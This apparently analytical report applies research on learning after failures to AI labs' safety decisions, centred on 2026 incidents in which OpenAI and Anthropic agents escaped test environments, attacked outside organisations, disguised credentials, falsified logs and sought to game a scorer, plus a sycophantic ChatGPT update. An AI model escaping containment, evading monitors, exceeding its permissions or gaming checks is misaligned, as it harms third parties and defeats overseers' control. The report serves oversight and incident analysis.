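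Suppose an AI company has many procedures for containing models during tests, each of which fails 10% of the time. It drops each procedure the first time it fails. Some procedures will last for 30 tests, but others will fail their first test and be left with a permanent recorded failure rate of 100%. The average of the recorded failure rates will be about 26%, even though the company has recorded every result correctly and all the procedures are equally reliable.

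The same bias can arise even if people only use an option less. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which results vary around a true average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner sees two results, then collects ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 on average, because the ten new results outweigh it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. The learner's final estimate is therefore too low by 0.14 on average, and it falls below the true value 59% of the time.

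More generally, suppose the learner starts with k results, then collects h more if their average is above the true value and l more if it is not. If σ is the standard deviation of the results, the average error is

−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)).

The error disappears when h equals l and reverses sign when l is larger. A company that tests models heavily after a poor start, but hardly retests those that started well, will therefore rate its models slightly too highly on average. A failure creates a lasting bias towards caution only if it leads people to gather less evidence, as they do when they abandon something.

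Bayesian updating only partly solves the problem. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners' beliefs are correct on average even when early results affect how much evidence they gather later. But if good early results lead to more sampling, and both the results and the learners' starting beliefs follow normal distributions, most learners end up below their starting estimate, while a minority end up far enough above it to balance the average. A committee that reasons perfectly can therefore still be more likely than not to become too pessimistic.

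The effect can also spread through a group. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "Collective Hot Stove Effect", in which shared opinions become biased in the same way. If one AI company reports that a new safeguard failed, other companies may decide not to try it, and then nobody will collect the results that could restore the safeguard's reputation.

Denrell and March find that the bias works mainly against risky and unfamiliar options. People who adapt more slowly or remember less reliably show less of it, but they also persist longer with options that really are bad. This drawback matters more for AI than it did for the cat, because wrongly avoiding a safe system means losing its benefits, while retrying a dangerous one could cause a disaster. A committee may therefore be right to leave some doubts unresolved, but it should remember how little evidence its low opinion rests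 on, particularly if a small, contained test could provide more.

### When one system's failure counts against others

People seem to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's, with money depending on the choice. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

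The loss of confidence can extend to other systems. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied reactions to failures in government services. People generalized from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more readily than from one official's failure to another official. Longoni and colleagues explain that people see AI systems as more alike than human beings are.

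Two copies of a model will usually make the same mistake when given the same input, and two models from one company may share training data, safeguards and staff. How far one system's failure should count against another depends on how likely it is that the two share its cause. Suppose the second system will fail in 20% of tests if it shares the fault and in 1% if it does not. Its expected failure rate is about 16% if there is an 80% chance that it shares the fault, but only about 2% if the chance is 5%. Treating these cases alike just because both systems are "AI" would therefore misstate the risk.

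A committee should therefore investigate the cause of a failure before deciding which other systems to restrict permanently. Until it knows the cause, it can reasonably restrict every system that might share the fault, as a temporary measure.

Homeowners seem to buy flood insurance after floods elsewhere without considering how similar their own risk is. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared 18 years of American flood insurance purchases with records of major floods. The government sets the price of this insurance and does not raise it for homes that have flooded, so changes in purchases mostly reflect changes in demand. In communities that did not flood but shared a television market with one that did, purchases rose about a third as much as in the flooded community.

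Distance from the flood made no difference within a television market. Whether the two communities had similar flood histories didn't matter either, although a flood somewhere with the same risks should have been more informative. Homeowners seem to have reacted to news coverage rather than to how much the flood revealed about the risk to their own homes. An AI incident with heavy news coverage could likewise lead a regulator to tighten its treatment of systems that have little in common with the one that failed.

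### How long the caution lasts

The number of insurance policies in the flooded communities rose by up to 9% and then steadily declined. Nine years after a flood, Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. Another flood led to the same rise and decline.

Most of these communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood should have changed the estimated risk very little. Gallagher simulated homeowners who updated correctly on a 50-year record, but the simulation could not reproduce the jump in purchases or the rapid decline. A model in which people give recent floods more weight than earlier ones fitted the data better.

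Purchases may have fallen back because newcomers knew nothing about earlier floods, even if nobody who lived through them forgot. The decline was faster in communities with growing populations, which supports this explanation, although the records did not show which individuals had dropped their policies. An AI company that hires quickly could lose its caution in the same way, without anyone on staff changing their mind.

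The later decline in insurance coverage may be a worse mistake than the initial jump. Gallagher notes a widespread view that too few homeowners have flood insurance. If so, an overreaction to a flood could bring coverage closer to the right level, and policies that renewed automatically or lasted several years could keep it there. As with the food-safety inspectors, a distorted reaction can improve a judgment that was too lax.

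Companies seem to go through a similar cycle. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from NASA's *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents and tested it on every pharmaceutical firm that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004. They found that a serious error pushes a firm towards safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency and innovation. They also found that this effect weakens with time, and that the activities that then replace safety work lead to further errors.

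The cycle alone would be weak evidence of forgetting, because some quiet period always separates one serious error from the next. More important is the finding that attention to safety declines during that period. The decline can be reasonable if the firm has fixed the fault, or if an AI company has replaced the model that failed and the old model's results no longer help much in judging the new one. It is a distortion if the fault remains and people have merely turned to something else.

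None of these studies gives a figure for AI. The effects lasted three days among obstetricians, most of a year or longer among doctors prescribing warfarin, and up to nine years among homeowners.

### When people react too little

So far, people have mostly reacted too strongly to a failure, but laboratory research on how people revise their beliefs has usually found that they react too weakly to new evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that both happen, depending on the strength of the evidence. People often know which way news should move their beliefs but not how far, so they treat it as moderately strong. As a result, they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

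In the main experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, a green one with more spades or a purple one with more diamonds. They then estimated the chance that it came from each deck. The researchers made the card stronger or weaker evidence by changing the mix of suits. In a 2023 version of the paper, they summarise the answers with the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76,

where S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table shows what this formula predicts for someone who starts out thinking both decks equally likely.

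| Correct belief after the card | Belief predicted by the formula |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

People switched from overreaction to underreaction at about 64%. They treated the very weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was.

The pattern also appeared outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence about the final result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, when it is much stronger evidence. Prices in betting and financial markets also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. The researchers had to use the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of market news, so the laboratory evidence is more direct.

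A committee that followed the formula when judging an AI model would react too weakly to an incident and then forget it too soon. In the earlier example of a model that is equally likely to be careless or careful, one breakout should move the odds of carelessness to 10:1, but the committee would move them only to about 5:1. It would also give slightly too much weight to each later clean run. If it judged the runs one at a time, it would be back to even odds after about 12 clean runs, when it should need about 24. A committee that looked at all the clean runs together might not relax so quickly, because participants who saw several cards at once gave too little weight to how many there were.

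The formula assumes that people notice the evidence, know which conclusion it supports and have a reasonable idea of its strength. Augenblick and colleagues say the pattern may not hold otherwise. People may disagree about whether a near miss is evidence of safety or danger. A frightening incident may also lead them to overestimate the strength of the evidence, as availability would predict. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model that predicts overreaction in complex environments, and testing an AI system is more complex than drawing a card.

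The warfarin study fits this account better than it may seem to. A major bleed is terrible, but it is weak evidence about a drug whose risks doctors already knew, so Augenblick and colleagues would predict an overreaction. How much harm an incident causes is separate from how much it reveals. If an AI agent wipes a hospital's records through a fault that engineers already understood, the damage is severe but the committee learns little about the risk. If a log shows that a model detected its monitor and found a way around it, the committee should change its mind a great deal, even if nobody was harmed.

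## OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May and let the work continue each time. After the break-in, the company halted some training and changed how it contains and monitors its models. Researchers can compare OpenAI's safety judgments before and after this serious failure, although most of the evidence comes from the company itself.

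### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI meant many of them to work alone and without the internet. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in May agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and that by May 26 some had used the server to reach the internet. The table draws on that account and on the technical report OpenAI published with it on August 26.

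| Date | What happened | Who saw it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team | No wider response followed |
| June 27 | Agents probed OpenAI's internal network | On-call responders | The test could continue |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the server, which then failed | The security team | Repair the server and restart testing on July 7 |
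| July 19–20 | Agents had entered more of OpenAI's systems, and Hugging Face's | The security team, then executives | Stop the tests |

The events of May, June and early July were both incidents and near misses, since the worst damage so far was a server outage. On May 26, agents in a separate experiment used strangers' exposed login details to create a data repository on Hugging Face. Although OpenAI found no link to the July break-in, this was unauthorised activity on Hugging Face's platform six weeks before it.

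The June 27 decision is the hardest to defend. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The responders correctly diagnosed the problem two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, but still advised that the test did not need to stop. The technical report gives no reason. Perhaps they saw probing a network as an expected part of a hacking test, much as NASA's engineers came to see frequent O-ring damage as normal. That is only a guess, and it would help to know how many similar alerts the staff had checked and rightly dismissed.

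On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They closed that route, revoked the agents' login details, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. Testing resumed on July 7. The repair had removed one weakness but had not changed the agents' tendency to look for others, and just after midnight on July 8 agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server.

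The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand what it implied, even though one team had seen agents using it in May and the on-call responders had identified it in June. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

Dividing the evidence this way can lead to a bad decision even if everyone reasons well. Suppose that each group initially sees a 10% chance that the models habitually look for ways out, and that each of the three signs is three times as likely if they do as if they don't. Seeing one sign raises the chance to 25%, and seeing all three raises it to 75% if the signs are independent. A group that would halt testing at 50% would therefore continue after seeing one sign, though it would have halted if it had seen all three.

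The delay probably also made the models more dangerous. While the original message board and the internet route were open, OpenAI trained the agents that rebuilt the board on July 8. Its later review found that serious unauthorised communication and attempts to probe surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour.

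OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly in how they judge the early signs. The shorter one says that some of them "should have triggered an earlier response", which admits a mistake, while the technical report says only that they "could have". The responders reached their diagnosis on June 27, before they knew the outcome, so hindsight bias cannot explain all of the criticism.

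### The limits on the outside investigation

The main independent check is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data after they raised questions about the first data sets.

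They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents mainly as looking for answers to their test. METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check, so agents that already had the answers gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

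OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

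METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its investigators had more than a thousand very long records to analyse and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

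The investigation therefore covers what the models did but not how OpenAI's staff responded. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw OpenAI's own review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its findings. But CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's side, and METR did not see or check OpenAI's report before publication. The public has to rely on OpenAI to learn who knew what in May, June and early July.

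### What stopped and when it restarted

On July 19 a monitoring tool raised another alert, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day they connected the activity to a break-in that Hugging Face had already made public. By July 25 OpenAI had shut down the model mainly responsible and others derived from it.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the wider pause. The table shows what OpenAI paused and the reasons it gave for resuming, starting with the restart before the break-in.

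| Work | Paused | Resumed | Grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests | About July 5 | July 7 | Repairs to the server |
| Research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | About July 20 | One by one, with many still paused on August 18 | A move to more secure environments |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks | By August 18 | Stronger isolation, simulated attacks and wider monitoring |
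| Largest reinforcement learning run | Before August 18 | August 28 | New safety and security requirements |
| Training and testing of the most capable models | September 20 | October 1 | An investigation of a new escape and two more layers of protection |

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI had good enough evidence to restart its largest run. On August 26, OpenAI said the run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended. On September 1, it announced that a large run, presumably the same one, had restarted on August 28 after the new requirements took effect. OpenAI reported good alignment results for Astra in the announcement, but the runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. It gave no threshold that the new run had to meet, so outsiders cannot check whether it set a standard in advance and kept to it.

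The same announcement rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI based this rating on tests of Astra's capabilities, not on the July break-in. Astra scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI also built a test from 20 recent ones, on which Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol. Human experts then directed Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had said on August 7 that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and Astra came out that month.

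On September 20, another model got out during training, using a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

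OpenAI's responses in May and September are the closest this case comes to one company judging the same incident twice. In late May, OpenAI continued work after agents reached the internet. In September, it stopped its most important training after one agent reached the internet, with no reported harm. The company had clearly become stricter, and it had good reasons. The July incident had shown that internet access could lead to a break-in, and OpenAI's models had become more capable. But the record does not show how much of the extra caution came from each reason, or whether a shorter halt would have been enough.

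Three days before that training resumed, OpenAI published draft guidelines on documenting the safety of training runs. The ideal would be a safety case, a structured argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework, so the guidelines did not provide a firm test for the restart.

On October 23, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. These agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated across tasks that should have been isolated. Deliberate attacks like these provide better evidence about containment than weeks without an incident.

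OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it considers alignment alone too unreliable to prevent harm at that stage. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI was still adding precautions four months after the break-in, which suggests that it had not quickly forgotten the incident, though the September escape had also reminded it of the risk.

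### Which faults the changes address

Several changes address faults that the break-in exposed. Before July, OpenAI monitored many training runs and most internal coding work, which it thought carried the greatest risk, but did not monitor the tests that led to the break-in. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a substantial commitment, but it also gives the company a reason to cut back after a period without incidents. If OpenAI monitored only half of its runs, it would save about half of that computing power but could not catch misconduct in the other half.

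The duty to pause addresses the mistake of June 27. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if monitors raise an alert of the highest severity and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of what happened before the *Challenger* launch. The June responders knew their alert was real, so they would have been expected to pause under this rule, but only if OpenAI had given the alert the highest severity rating.

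The September escape suggests that the rule alone was not enough, since stopping the work took two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes allowed for clearing an alert. OpenAI launched Control Room, a central system for stopping research work, on November 9, according to its *Safety* news page. 日本時事新聞 reports that it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This would have helped in September if staff had decided to stop the work but had no quick way to do so. If they spent most of the two and a half hours deciding, the automatic stop introduced for internet access is the more useful change.

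OpenAI also changed its training, which now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. The test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the rules. The July 5 repair closed one route out of one server, while the training change addresses a cause that could produce trouble in many settings.

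Other measures were more specific to the last failure. OpenAI switched off the evaluation that the agents had been trying to cheat on. This made sense while the cause was unknown, but other impossible tasks could lead to the same behaviour. The decoy test on which Astra did so well drew on that evaluation, and OpenAI had concentrated Astra's alignment training on obeying security restrictions and staying within its task. The clean result is good evidence that Astra would not repeat July's behaviour in a similar setting, but weaker evidence about other failures. The agent that escaped in September was working on a task that involved searching for information, not a hacking test.

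The stricter protections for Astra's customers need a justification other than the incident. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the break-in if the tests had used them. If so, the incident did not reveal a weakness in those safeguards. Astra's greater ability may justify stronger ones. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new protections may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

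### Would the new monitors have raised the alarm?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But when OpenAI went back over the old records, it improved its detection of this kind of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". It does not say how much of that improvement went into the current monitoring. If much of it did, the test is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch an incident OpenAI had not already studied.

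A fairer test would run the monitors as they were before July on the July records. Another would run the current monitors on incidents that nobody had used to improve them. The September escape comes close to the second test, and its detection within 15 minutes is better evidence than any replay of July. But it is only one success, and a monitor that misses half of all escapes would have had an even chance of catching it. Any escape that the monitors missed altogether may also not be in the record.

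The number of false alarms also matters. Suppose that 100 in every million runs contain serious misconduct, and that a monitor catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless runs. About 7% of its alerts are real. If OpenAI lowers the threshold so that the monitor catches 95 but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs, only about 2% of alerts are real. The second monitor would look better in a replay of July, where everyone knows that misconduct occurred. In daily use, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms per million runs instead of 1,000, and staff might start to dismiss them. OpenAI's claim covers only how early the alarm would have come, so it doesn't show whether the monitors became better at distinguishing misconduct from harmless behavior or just have a lower threshold.

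Monitoring that depends on written reasoning may also work less well with future models. The agents in July described their plans openly, but Astra is less likely to do so. Some agents tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a separate copy, but monitoring would then depend on keeping that copy secure.

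Even if OpenAI's claim is correct, an earlier alarm would have prevented the break-in only if somebody had acted on it. The June 27 alert gave OpenAI two weeks' notice, far more than the extra day OpenAI now says it would have had, yet the test continued. The duty to pause may therefore matter more than better detection.

### A warning shot or a lapse in security?

OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On this view, it showed that capable agents can get around technical barriers, work together without permission and take dangerous actions that no human directed. If so, every company with similar models should become more cautious. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also treated the attack as unprecedented. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details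 and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

Others thought OpenAI was presenting its own failure as a milestone. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the company's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that sells powerful models has some interest in describing an accident as proof of their power. By contrast, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

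There is a strong case for calling the Hugging Face incident a security lapse. Many research runs shared the same login details for the server, the monitors were off, and staff let a test continue after realizing that its agents had broken the rules. OpenAI later found that running a model with the instructions and software of its public products could reduce the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. Ordinary precautions OpenAI already had would probably have made a large difference.

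Poor security does not seem to be the whole explanation, because repairs did not end the problem. Agents found a new route out within about a day of the July restart. Another escaped in September, after much more extensive repairs, and OpenAI's own attack agents found further routes out of the strengthened environment. Each route depended on some flaw in the defences, as every break-in does, but the models' persistence in searching for flaws and the number they found were new. Poor security and the models' persistence therefore both seem to explain the escapes. The security lapse justifies caution about OpenAI's procedures and about any company that runs tests in the same way, while the persistence justifies caution wherever developers train similar models.

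The incident had surprisingly little effect on OpenAI's risk ratings for its models. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's technical report says the break-in showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". Platformer reported that some safety experts thought the attack put OpenAI's models at the Critical level. Yet OpenAI called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, and in August it described Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack, as High.

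OpenAI was willing to treat Astra as possibly Critical because it could not rule the danger out. A real attack on another company was at least as good a reason to apply that standard to the models that carried it out. One argument against a higher rating is that the attack does not prove a single agent could have done the same, since hundreds took part, some with far more computing effort than OpenAI's customers can use. The agents also relied partly on login details that other people had exposed. And OpenAI had locked away the model mainly responsible, so a higher rating would have changed little for that model, though the rating also matters for judging other models of similar ability.

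## Other laboratory decisions after failures and quiet periods

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is unusually well documented, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have also made other decisions after failures. The table compares four of these decisions. Both companies have also rewritten safety rules when no incident had forced them to.

| Failure | What the company knew before | What happened | What changed | Did the change last? |
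|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Some testers felt uneasy | ChatGPT became a flatterer | Bad behaviour can block a launch | Unclear |
| OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | Its tests had not caught the problem | The model got around its limits | A pause, new tests and new monitoring | Yes, but OpenAI soon made the monitoring less intrusive |
| Claude's break-ins (found July and August 2026) | Milder forms of the same behaviour | Models entered outside systems during tests | Pauses, stronger isolation and live monitoring | Most work resumed within weeks under the new controls |
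| Anthropic's biological safeguard (May 2025 to April 2026) | Its risk report had overlooked the gap | Filters were off for 133 million exchanges | Anthropic closed the gap and raised a risk rating | The higher rating appeared in August |

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

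Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its launch tests measured it. The company launched the update because of the positive user results, and later described this as "the wrong call".

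Hindsight may have influenced that verdict, since a vague remark from a tester is easy to forget when a launch goes well. Even so, OpenAI probably misread its evidence at the time. People often like flattery, so a flattering model should do well in a trial that measures how much people like it. The good result was roughly as likely with a flattering model as with a sound one, so it was weak evidence that the model was sound. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and its user trials counted the same kind of rating.

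The testers' unease deserved more weight, though perhaps not enough to block the update on its own. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of flawed updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to about 14%. This would justify a few more days of testing if a delay would do little harm, but about 86% of the delayed updates would be sound. To set the right weight, OpenAI would need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble.

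OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, proposed changes to the model, such as different training and more guardrails. The fuller review a few days later also changed how OpenAI decides whether to launch a model. Deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The new tests should improve sensitivity, but letting impressions block a launch tightens the criterion and will delay some harmless updates.

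OpenAI wrote all this a week after the failure, when it could only describe its intentions. The best sign that the change had lasted would be OpenAI holding back a high-scoring update because testers disliked it, but companies rarely announce such decisions.

### A long-running model that got around its limits

OpenAI gave a limited internal group access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when blocked, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which staff told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment and then submitted its results on GitHub. In another case, it disguised a login credential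 to get past a scanner and openly wrote that it was doing so.

OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries credited it. The submission was only a better way to train a small model, but the incident shows that a pause cannot take back what a model has already released.

OpenAI paused access after these failures, turned them into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. It also built a monitor that examines all of the model's work in a session, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something no one would have approved. The monitor can pause the session until the user reviews it.

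Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged every case they missed to be of low severity. But some of the missed cases were harmless partly by luck. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, and failed. Rating such actions by their results is a form of outcome bias. The rating should be based on the damage they could have done, though that might also have been small.

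OpenAI says its first controls were "deliberately conservative" and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the controls. Starting too strict and relaxing later makes sense when a company doesn't yet know how many false alarms to expect. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI had good evidence for the later change. A looser criterion lets more misconduct through unless the monitor's sensitivity also improves.

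OpenAI may have improved its monitor in this way, for instance by teaching it to recognise harmless behaviour, but it published no catch rates or false-alarm rates from before and after the tuning. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. This is weak support for the loosening, because OpenAI relied partly on the monitor it was adjusting to detect circumvention, and a monitor that raises fewer alarms may also find less misconduct. Rerunning the monitor on the old cases and some new ones after each adjustment would have been a better check.

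The clean record also covered only part of OpenAI's work. OpenAI published it on July 20, as its staff were discovering that agents in a different, unmonitored part had broken into Hugging Face.

Anthropic similarly relaxed a strict safeguard on Claude Fable 5, a public model. It launched the model with a very broad filter on biology questions because a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules to exempt harmless uses, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. Better knowledge explains this loosening well, because Anthropic worked out which kinds of questions to allow rather than simply relying on a lack of attacks.

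### Claude models in other organisations' systems

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day the review began, and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a model was trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

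Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It also used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the attacks.

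At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop, since that model was the newest of the three.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that diagnosis. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic had also treated the research model's good behaviour as a sign of progress, but that model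 continued the attack in most of the repeated runs, so the original outcome may have been luck.

In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low. METR added that its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. It was reasonable to count that as evidence, and the January break-in happened in testing rather than public use. But neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the break-in when they made this judgment.

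According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they take effect. Outside testers must now check that an environment is sealed before each evaluation and tell the model which targets are off limits. By the end of August, cybersecurity tests and most training had resumed, though some high-risk training environments were still waiting for review.

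Anthropic had also tightened its standards before it knew of any break-in. In February, it discarded three days of training because a model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps are evidence against the idea that companies act only after a public failure, although Anthropic described many of them when it had reason to emphasize how careful it had been.

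The spring work failed to cover tests run by outside partners, where the break-ins occurred, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's public models behaved much better. The result supports the decision to spend so much on removing faulty environments, though Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause of the break-ins.

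Later checks gave mixed results. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a new monitor that reviews the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims about being in a simulation.

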